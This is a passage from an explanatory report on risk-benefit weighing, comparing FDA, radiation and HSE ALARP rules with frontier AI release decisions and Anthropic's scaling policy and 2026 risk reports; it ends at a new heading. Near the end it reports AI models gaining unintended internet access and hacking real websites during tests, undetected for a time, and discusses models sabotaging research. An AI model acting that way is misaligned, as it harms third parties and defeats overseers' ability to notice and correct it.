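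The row for current treatments can determine the outcome. The FDA tolerates more risk from a drug for patients who have no other effective treatment, and less from one that competes with several safer drugs or that healthy people would take to prevent a disease. If a drug's risks outweigh its benefits for patients in general, the agency may still approve it for a group that benefits more, or at a lower dose.

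The FDA weighed the benefits and risks of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, twice. It approved the drug in November 2004, after trials in which it cut relapses by about two-thirds. Three months later its makers suspended sales because patients in the trials had developed a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Researchers checked about 3,000 people who had taken the drug, confirmed only the three cases already known, and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. The FDA now had an estimate of the risk, and in June 2006 it let the drug return, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed, and only through a programme that registered patients and monitored them to catch new infections early.

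Most of this weighing concerns the people who take the drug and may suffer its side effects. Opioid painkillers are an exception, because the FDA also considers addiction, overdose and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed them. An opioid's benefit to patients therefore has to outweigh the harm to other people as well. This makes opioids a closer parallel to an AI model that criminals could misuse.

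### Radiation limits that benefits cannot override

Radiation rules consider benefits from the first step. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national rules follow, set out three principles in its 2007 recommendations, to be applied in order. The first, justification, requires that a new source of radiation do more good than harm. The commission therefore rejects deliberately adding radioactive material to toys and cosmetics, however small the dose.

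Suppose a factory wants to use a radioactive source to find weld cracks that other methods miss, and shows that this would prevent serious accidents. It must then apply the principle of optimisation by keeping doses and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. It might build thicker walls or operate the source from another room. Finally, it must respect dose limits. A worker may receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year. The limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year.

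If the best shielding still left a worker with 30 millisieverts every year, the factory would have to change the work or give it up, even if its inspections saved many lives. Benefits cannot justify exceeding the dose limits, whereas in the heart pump case they could justify a risk that had failed the criteria. The limits apply only to planned exposures, though, and not to patients, whose doctors choose the dose their treatment needs. Emergency workers may also exceed the limits when saving lives.

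### Three regions of industrial risk

HSE first developed its approach for nuclear power stations, and HSE later observed that regulators were applying it more and more to other major industrial risks. The approach combines a fixed limit with a weighing of costs and benefits below the limit. HSE gives these figures for one person's risk of death in a year:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
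|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing controls working and take any further reasonable steps |

HSE treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", but allows an activity to continue for exceptional reasons. It also describes all the figures as guidelines. Firefighters, for example, may enter a building where their risk is briefly far above the limit.

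In practice the limits rarely force anyone to stop. In 1999–2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000, which HSE had derived from the activities that are hardest to control. HSE has banned few things outright, one of which is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very difficult to control. Public concern can also lead to stricter rules. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical death rate was low.

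HSE proposes a separate limit for large accidents. The chance of an accident at a single industrial site killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from these plants just tolerable after the operators had made improvements. Benefits cannot override the limit today, but they influenced where it was set, because ministers were deciding how much danger to accept from plants they wanted to keep.

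### How much an operator must spend

Most industrial risks lie between the two boundaries, where the ALARP test determines how much an operator must do to reduce them. The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE interprets this as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk.

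To apply the gross disproportion test, inspectors divide the cost of a precaution by the value of the harm it would prevent. The disproportion factor is the highest ratio at which the operator must still pay for the precaution. No court has fixed this factor and HSE has no formula for it, but HSE lists rules of thumb: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

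Suppose a new ventilation system would reduce the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and would last 20 years. With a value of £2 million per death prevented, the calculation is:

- Deaths prevented: 100 workers × 20 years × 1 in 10,000 = 0.2
- Value of preventing them: 0.2 × £2 million = £0.4 million
- Most the employer must spend: £0.4 million × 3 = £1.2 million

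If the system costs £1 million, two and a half times what it is worth, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the employer still has to install it.

The result depends on details that an employer might be tempted to adjust, such as the discount rate. Analysts give less weight to future effects than to present ones. HSE discounts safety benefits at 1.5 per cent a year and other effects at 3.5 per cent, because it reasons that people value safety more as they grow richer. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* of changes to accident reporting uses the same two rates. At 1.5 per cent, the benefit of the ventilation falls to about £343,000, and three times that is £1.03 million, so the employer must still pay for it. At 3.5 per cent, the employer would have to spend at most about £853,000, so it could refuse.

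If the system instead cost £1.5 million, which is 3.75 times the undiscounted benefit, the employer would have to show that it had used cautious figures before it could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Estimates of rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Under the HSE checklist, a result is not compelling if the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty in the inputs. The employer also could not argue that it can't afford the system, because HSE ignores a company's finances when it decides what is reasonable. If several options pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk.

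HSE expects operators to follow established good practice first, and in most cases does not expect a cost-benefit analysis. Operators cannot use one to argue for less than good practice or to justify a risk in the unacceptable region.

When an employer judges whether a safety measure is required under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it may count only its own costs. If installing ventilation closes a factory for a month, the employer can include its lost production but not the inconvenience to customers. An AI developer under the same rule could not cite the public's delayed access to a useful product as a reason to reject a safeguard. ALARP compares the cost of making an activity safer with the harm this prevents. The value of the activity itself matters earlier, when society decides whether to tolerate the risk.

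For rare disasters, the test can require little spending. The HSE checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would not have to spend more than about £93,000. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, that limit would be £9.3 million. An engineer who has years of data on valve failures may be able to tell these probabilities apart, but an AI developer estimating the risk of a new kind of attack probably cannot.

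### Comparing release with the alternatives

A project can have large net benefits and still be a bad choice if a better option is available. The FDA compares a new drug with existing treatments, and HSE's inspectors compare a precaution with other precautions. For an AI developer, one alternative to releasing a model immediately is to wait until the developer has better safeguards.

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model needs three months to finish a stronger filter. Each quarter of general use brings £25 million in benefits to the public. With the present filter it also causes £40 million of expected harm, which the stronger filter would reduce to £5 million. The developer could also give the model only to hospitals and other vetted customers for the first quarter, with £15 million in benefits and £2 million of expected harm. Over the first year, in millions of pounds, the options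 compare as follows:

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit | Net if harm is ten times lower | Net if harm is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, add the filter later | 100 | 55 | 45 | 94.5 | −450 |
| Wait three months for the filter | 75 | 15 | 60 | 73.5 | −75 |
| Vetted customers first, then everyone | 90 | 17 | 73 | 88.3 | −80 |

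A developer that compared immediate release only with never releasing would find a net benefit of £45 million and go ahead. Waiting three months would be better by £15 million, because it would avoid £40 million of harm and lose £25 million in benefits. The developer should not count the whole £100 million in benefits as lost to delay, since most of them would still arrive.

Which option is best also depends on the estimate of harm. If the true harm is ten times lower than estimated, immediate release is best, and if it is ten times higher, the developer should not release the model at all. When estimates are this poor, analysts can test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Planners use this approach, called robust decision making, for climate and disaster risks, but Ziosi and colleagues regard its suitability for frontier AI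 as largely untested. In the table, starting with vetted customers is best on the central estimate and only £6.2 million worse than the best option if the harm is low. It is far less damaging than immediate release if the harm is high, and the developer could stop after the first quarter if it saw signs of trouble.

Frontier AI can meet this condition. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can delay a release, restrict it to certain customers or withdraw it. It has fewer options after publishing a model for anyone to download, because it cannot take back the copies. A rival may supply much the same benefits and harms during the three months, which would change the figures in the table, but the table would still be needed.

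### Evidence of equal strength

The FDA does not let a company offset a proven side effect with a hoped-for benefit. The draft guidance on ISO 14971 similarly advises manufacturers to rely on objective evidence and leave out "purely theoretical risks and benefits". The definition of benefit under ISO 14971 is broad and can include a positive effect on public health, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

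Excluding theoretical risks is fair for a heart pump, because trials of a few hundred patients show both the deaths it prevents and the clots it causes. For frontier AI, the same rule would favour release, because a developer could count millions of finished software programs as benefits and exclude a biological attack as theoretical.

HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. As uncertainty grows, it moves towards stricter measures, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It may then focus more on how bad the consequences would be than on how likely they are. This protects people from dangers that nobody has measured, but HSE admits that basing decisions on worst cases can lead it to overestimate risks and impose disproportionate costs.

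A fair comparison would hold benefits and harms to the same standard of evidence. If a developer includes medicines that its model might help to discover over the next ten years, it should also include attacks that the model might make possible in that time, with an uncertainty range for each. If it counts only observed harms, it should leave out future medicines. Everyday benefits and harms, such as time saved on programming and money lost to fraud, can be compared on equal terms because developers and police forces can collect data on both. Catastrophic harm cannot be compared in this way, and that is unlikely to change as evidence accumulates, since the most direct evidence would be a catastrophe.

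### Limits that hold whatever the benefits

Without a limit on risk, a large enough benefit can justify almost anything, and people hope for very large benefits from AI. A developer that expects its models to add £1 trillion to the economy could accept a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster costing £50 trillion and still calculate an expected gain of £500 billion, leaving aside whether money can measure such a loss. This is why radiation regulators and HSE set a maximum risk before they consider how much an activity is worth.

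HSE's limit for large accidents suggests how strict an equivalent for AI might be. The withdrawn HSE guidance extends the limit to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths therefore becomes 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, ten times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that the imaginary AI developer's board adopted. The same guidance puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times below HSE's limit, at 1 in 10 million. HSE designed its criterion for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit very different risks, so these figures are only a rough guide for AI.

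Suppose the developer estimates the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people at 1 in 200,000. This is in the tolerable region, so the developer would apply the ALARP test. A further filter that halved the risk would prevent 0.0025 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £5,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend only £50,000 a year on it. But two inputs to the estimate, the number of groups that will try and their chance of success, could each be wrong by a factor of ten. The true risk could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 20 million, which is broadly acceptable, to 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the limit and which no benefit could justify. The developer cannot tell which of the three regions its model is in, so it does not know whether the ALARP test applies.

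When an estimate is weak, HSE usually insists on good practice, but that helps less with a new technology. HSE warns that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it, so a developer could not defend its filter merely by showing that every rival uses a similar one.

Existing frontier safety frameworks only partly meet this condition. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish developers such as Meta, whose thresholds can lead them to withhold a model or stop developing it, from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose thresholds require stronger safeguards. Meta's approach is closer to a fixed limit, although in its 2025 framework it also assesses benefits alongside risks. Anthropic weighs benefits in its risk reports, but without such a limit.

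It is also unclear whether a limit should apply to each risk separately or to all of a model's risks combined. A worker's radiation dose combines exposure from every source at the factory into one number. A frontier model may help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and developers usually judge each danger separately. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to add these risks up, and no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. In radiation protection, one worker above the dose limit is enough to make the whole operation unacceptable.

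## How a developer argues that benefits justify the risk

Anthropic has made the fullest public case that the benefits of frontier AI justify its risks. Until February 2026, it had little need to make this case, because its policy was to reduce each model's risk to an acceptable level or stop, however useful the model might be. It now regularly publishes a report in which it weighs risks against benefits, and it may argue that going ahead adds little to the danger its competitors already create.

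### The promise before February 2026

In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. It set a standard of safeguards for each capability threshold. For instance, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon needed "AI Safety Level 3" protections. These had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and attempts by groups such as criminal hackers and terrorists to steal it.

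Anthropic also committed to treating a model as though it had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. If the required safeguards were not ready, it could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. Failing that, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one. If it could not protect the model against theft, it would delete the model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to take such drastic steps.

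Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it set the standards in this scheme. After that, a model's usefulness could not justify a missing safeguard, much as a factory's usefulness cannot justify a radiation dose above the limit.

The promise had two gaps. Anthropic had not yet worked out what the next level of safeguards would contain, so for the most dangerous models it had promised to meet a standard that did not exist. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The footnote supports Holden Karnofsky's point that Anthropic had never bound itself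 as tightly as many people believed. Version 3 made this argument about competitors central to the policy.

### The collective-action argument

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which no single party can get the result everyone would prefer. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one of them pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models, so the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

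Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not, but it expects to carry out its own plans regardless.

A simplified case with two developers shows how the reasoning works. Each must decide whether to pause for a year to build better safeguards, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on both:

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
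| Both continue | 10% |
| One pauses | 9% |
| Both pause | 1% |

Suppose society values a year of either developer's work as much as a 3-percentage-point cut in this risk. If the rival continues, pausing lowers the risk by 1 point but gives up work worth 3 points, so even a developer that cares only about the public good should continue. If the rival pauses, pausing as well lowers the risk by 8 points and gives up the same amount of work, so the developer should pause. Pausing together is much better than continuing together, because it removes 9 points of risk and gives up work worth 6. But each developer will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

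Anthropic's claim goes further than this table. It thinks that pausing while its rivals continue might raise the risk, say from 10 to 11 per cent, which could happen if its presence at the frontier makes those rivals safer. Its announcement of the change, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, offers some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies have since added filters against biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's.

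The timing fits, but governments were asking for such commitments in the same period, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The policy that rivals copied also contained the promise to pause. Any company that copies version 3 will adopt narrower promises to delay, which apply only in certain competitive situations.

### What a risk report has to contain

In each risk report under version 3.4, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each danger after safeguards. It must discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold and whether its safeguards meet the industry-wide recommendation. It then assesses the overall risk, explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and sets out its plans. It must also review its earlier decisions, including any safeguards it changed or goals it missed.

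Anthropic publishes these reports periodically, not with each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it doesn't have to weigh the benefits until the next periodic report, which may come months later. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks before anyone can buy it. A periodic report can still lead Anthropic to withdraw a model, but by then customers depend on it and rivals have responded to it.

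Extra duties apply if Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own share is small. It must then also describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its present models or advancing the frontier;
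- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve the report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy. If the argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

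These duties sensibly make the argument harder to use, but Anthropic controls when they apply. If it rates the absolute risk as "low", it doesn't have to compare itself with competitors or seek the extra approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so has considerable influence over what counts as a major role. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models.

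### The February determination

In the first report under the new policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from each danger as low or very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the argument for one of these ratings inadequate. Anthropic applied each rating to both marginal and absolute risk, but it used "absolute" unusually, to mean the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

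"Absolute" risk, as Anthropic defines it, measures whether the world would be safe if every developer behaved as Anthropic does, not how safe the world is. Suppose that four developers have safeguards that let through one group of attackers in 2,000, and a fifth lets through one in 20. Anthropic's definition would treat the fifth as if it were as careful as the others. The "absolute" risk could therefore be low even though attackers who chose the fifth developer's product would get through a hundred times as often.

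Anthropic then describes three kinds of benefit to society, leaving out those that the industry would supply without it. The first is useful work that it makes a special effort to support. It gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70 to 75 per cent, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. The second is developing safety practices and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt, which it thinks only a competitive frontier company can do well. The third is informing the public and governments about what AI can do. It says it would lack credibility in this role if it did not build leading models.

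Anthropic is being cautious when it leaves out benefits that rivals would supply, because it does not discount its risks in the same way. But the second and third benefits come mostly from making AI less dangerous, and Anthropic is one of the companies creating the danger. These benefits count in its favour only if rivals would have built similar systems without it. The case for its benefits therefore depends on the same assumption as the argument from marginal risk, and both fail if that assumption is wrong.

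Anthropic also admits that it may be speeding up its rivals. They can train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a method called distillation, or work out its techniques. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole field. Anthropic says this acceleration could be harmful because it leaves researchers less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but too weak to be very dangerous, and governments less time to write laws. It says acceleration could also be beneficial, because it may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states, and because advanced AI may be safer if it arrives through today's training methods, before computer hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could be even faster. Anthropic does not decide whether the overall effect is good or bad, and the effect could be larger than all the direct risks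 in the report, so the net benefit remains in doubt.

The determination itself takes up two sentences in a report of about 100 pages. In the first, Anthropic repeats that the risks are low, with a caveat about acceleration. In the second, it says that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities". Anthropic does not estimate the size of the benefits, compare its course with a slower one, or say what level of risk would fail the test.

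It defends this brevity on the grounds that the risks are low, and says that the discussion of benefits may have to play a larger part in the justification if the risks rise. HSE similarly does not ask operators for a detailed analysis when industrial risks fall in its broadly acceptable region. But HSE sets a numerical boundary for that region, while "low" has no numerical definition.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic weighs a specific choice, which is much more useful because a reader can see which safeguard the company held back and what it hoped to gain. It had not extended its filters to cover every use of a model that might help someone design a new type of biological weapon. Doing so could block a great deal of beneficial life sciences research, and Anthropic was not sure that any way of making this risk very low would be worth that loss to society. By the summer, the company had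 become more cautious. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the filters on a later model, Mythos 5, "draconian" for anything biological.

### Higher ratings and the same conclusion

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The ratings changed as follows:

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in important positions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
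| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known types: very low but not negligible. New types: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic raised the first rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi notes that in one set of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review that it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. In thezvi's view, this undermines one of the main arguments for a low rating, that Anthropic would notice if its models were persistently misbehaving.

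Webull reports that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. Anthropic says that AI makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The Next Web reports that Anthropic corrected its February rating of weapons risk from very low to low after finding a gap in its biological safeguards.

Anthropic still believes that its work passes the cost-benefit test. According to thezvi, the benefits Anthropic cites this time include delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, refusing to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting some safety laws, and publishing information about its own failures. Thezvi gives these claims some credit and can see both sides, but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether it should exist. He is inclined to rate the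 risk of misalignment as medium, and doubts that anyone has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium".

Anthropic may be right both times, since large enough benefits could outweigh the August risks as well as the February ones. But it has never said how large the benefits are, so nobody outside the company can work out how far the risk ratings would have to rise before the benefits no longer justified the risks.

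The August report also revealed an internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release. Thezvi suggests that it may be too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or that releasing it might spur on competitors. On a test built from research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 per cent of the problems and Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3 per cent. Keeping such a model inside the company removes the risk that customers misuse it, but the model could still sabotage research or be stolen, and Anthropic's security standard does not cover attacks by the most capable states. The public bears part of the remaining risks, but gets the benefits only if Anthropic's faster research eventually helps people outside the company.

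The report may be flawed as a justification, but it gave outsiders a great deal of evidence against Anthropic. Thezvi had been sceptical of these reports and now calls himself a fan, because the company voluntarily disclosed embarrassing mistakes. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

### What a fuller weighing would involve

Anthropic has published some of the numbers that a proper cost-benefit test would need. For new types of biological weapon, thezvi reports these estimates from August:

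| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A given state or group seriously tries to make one | 1 to 10% |
| An attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1 to 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon or lets it escape within ten years | 5 to 20% |

Multiplying the three steps gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each state or group. thezvi reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same steps would give for ten states or groups.

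Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, estimates that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. If the figure is $200 billion, one such event costs $20 trillion. Anthropic thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much harm, or at least $200 trillion. Using $200 trillion, the expected damage is $400 billion a year at the top of the probability range, a 1 in 500 yearly chance, and $1 billion a year at the bottom.

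If a developer's models raise this chance by a tenth, they cause between $100 million and $40 billion of expected harm a year from this danger alone. Discounts for charities and better tools for scientists might well be worth more than $100 million, but it is much less obvious that they, or the safety practices Anthropic has passed on to rivals, are worth $40 billion. The developer could pass or fail the test depending on which guess is used, and the guesses differ by a factor of 400. Thezvi thinks even the highest estimate of the chance is too low.

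A calculation like this would show which disagreements matter, though it would not settle whether Anthropic should continue. Readers who accept the lower estimates could stop arguing about charity discounts, while those who accept the higher ones could ask Anthropic to name benefits worth tens of billions of dollars. The two-sentence determination contains nothing that either group could dispute.

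### When a small addition is a good argument

Anthropic has not yet relied on marginal risk in a determination, because it rates the absolute risk as low. If that rating rises, marginal risk will probably become the main argument, and in some cases it is a good one. In the earlier example, ten groups of attackers each have a 2 in 100 chance of success if they get a model's full help. If a careful developer's safeguards let through one group in 2,000, and a rival sells an equally capable model whose safeguards let through one in 20, the rival's model alone creates a risk of about 1 in 100 a year. The careful developer adds at most 1 in 10,000. If it withdrew its model, the total risk would fall by about 1%, and honest customers would lose the safer product.

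This reasoning works because attackers can choose between the two models. It doesn't work for misalignment. The risk that a rival's AI system might sabotage the rival's research doesn't reduce the risk that Anthropic's system will sabotage Anthropic's, so the two risks add up. The reasoning also requires the rival to have an equally capable model already. The first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability can't argue that the danger already existed, and thezvi thinks Anthropic probably has the most capable models in the world.

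A developer also cannot treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed. Thezvi observes that companies push harder when they fall behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI. If one company's release leads another to launch a risky model three months early, the first company is partly responsible for the extra three months of risk. Comparing its model with the rival's after both releases would leave out those months.

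### How small additions accumulate

The size of the added risk also depends on what a developer compares it with. A static baseline is fixed at one date. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with its model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, to measure how much risk the current generation of models was creating. Its present threshold for new types of weapon likewise uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A moving baseline is whatever exists at the time, including rivals' latest models. Marginal-risk arguments usually rely on a moving baseline.

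With a moving baseline, risk can grow a great deal without any developer taking a large step. Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and each new release adds 10 per cent to the risk at the time:

| Releases | Yearly chance (in 10,000) | Latest addition, moving baseline | Total increase, static baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
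| 10 | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.73 | 10% | 573% |

Five developers that each release two models a year would together reach the tenth release within a year. If society had set a limit of 2 in 10,000, the eighth release would exceed it, even though that release raised the risk by no greater a proportion than the first. No company would be responsible for the total risk, even though each could pass its own test every time.

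Real risks may not compound so neatly, because developers retire old models and improve their filters, and defenders use AI too. A static baseline also becomes less informative with age. The risk attributed to a new model eventually includes help that anyone can get free from an older one, and withdrawing the new model would then protect nobody. A developer needs the moving baseline to predict what would happen if it alone held a model back, while governments, or developers acting together, need the static one to see whether total risk has become too high.

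### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic still makes two promises to delay development and release when its competitors' behaviour would make a delay worthwhile. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a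 significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but this third promise does not require it to delay.

In the two-developer example, the second promise is the right kind of response because a careful rival then knows that its own caution will not be wasted. But neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic describes in explaining why it changed the policy. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

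The burden of proof has also reversed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. It now has to delay only if it has good evidence about other companies, which mostly keep their unreleased models and security secret. If two developers each wait for strong evidence that the other is being cautious, both will continue, and the risk in the example stays at 10 per cent. Their promises would be more effective if outside inspectors could check each company's safeguards and share their findings with the other.

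OpenAI also takes competitors into account. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but the minimum it must meet could still fall whenever the least careful developer weakened its protections.

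Meta's 2025 framework built a comparison with what is already available elsewhere into its threshold. It asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so help that an attacker could already get from another source would count for less. Anthropic and OpenAI have to announce when they rely on competitors' behaviour, but under a threshold like Meta's, a competitor's release can make a model acceptable without the company changing any rule or explaining anything to the public.

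All of these commitments depend on companies keeping to thresholds that they can rewrite. Thezvi says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model seemed dangerous but had not quite crossed it, he would expect the company to act as though it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. He also accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, or they would never dare to adopt a strict one. But he wants them to meet a much higher standard before changing one, especially with a release pending, and to accept some real losses even when a rule has come to look foolish.

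Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and published its reasons both times. Under the July wording, a speed-up from AI does not count towards the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays level or slows, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says that it wants to detect research that keeps accelerating, and that this has proved hard to define. The same threshold determines which models count as highly capable, so rewording it also changes when either promise to delay would take effect.

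## Reducing, transferring, accepting or avoiding a risk

An organisation that has weighed a risk against the benefits of taking it can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, reduce it with safeguards, transfer the cost of a loss to somebody else, or accept it as it is. Most organisations combine the four. A shipping company may keep its vessels out of a war zone, service their engines, insure their hulls and accept occasional late arrivals.

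If criminals could use the flaw-finding model against a hospital, the hospital's safety depends on which treatment the developer chooses:

| Treatment | What the developer does | Chance that criminals shut down the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Does not release the model | Falls to what it would be without the release |
| Reduce | Adds filters, monitors use, checks who its customers are | Falls, by an amount the developer has to estimate |
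| Transfer | Buys insurance, or makes customers pay for misuse | Stays the same, unless the insurer insists on better safeguards |
| Accept | Releases the model and records why | Stays the same |

ISO 31000 describes acceptance as retaining a risk "by informed decision". A developer that bears a risk it never noticed has not accepted that risk in this sense.

### How an organisation chooses

Suppose a furniture maker's warehouse has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fire that would destroy £10 million of stock, an expected loss of £100,000 a year. Sprinklers costing £30,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to £10,000, so the company installs them. A £10 million loss would still ruin it, so it pays an insurer £15,000 a year to cover anything above the first £50,000, which it accepts itself. The premium is more than the remaining expected loss, but the company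 prefers a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin.

These calculations work because only the company bears the loss, and money can compensate for it. If the stock were explosive and the warehouse stood beside a school, insurance would not protect the children. The company would have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and, if the risk were still above the limit, store the stock elsewhere.

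Organisations usually try reduction before avoidance because avoidance gives up the benefit along with the risk. A hospital that stopped performing surgery would have no deaths in surgery, but some of its patients would die without an operation. Avoidance can also move a risk elsewhere. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. If the developer withholds the flaw-finding model, hospitals may leave their flaws unrepaired, and some customers may turn to a rival with a weaker filter.

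Avoiding a risk is right when it would stay above the limit even with every practicable safeguard, or when people can get much the same benefit more safely. Avoiding it temporarily can also be right if the harm would be irreversible and the organisation could learn much more about its likelihood by waiting. The organisation should still check whether stopping the activity removes the whole risk, since someone could steal even an unreleased model.

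### Safeguards that fail together

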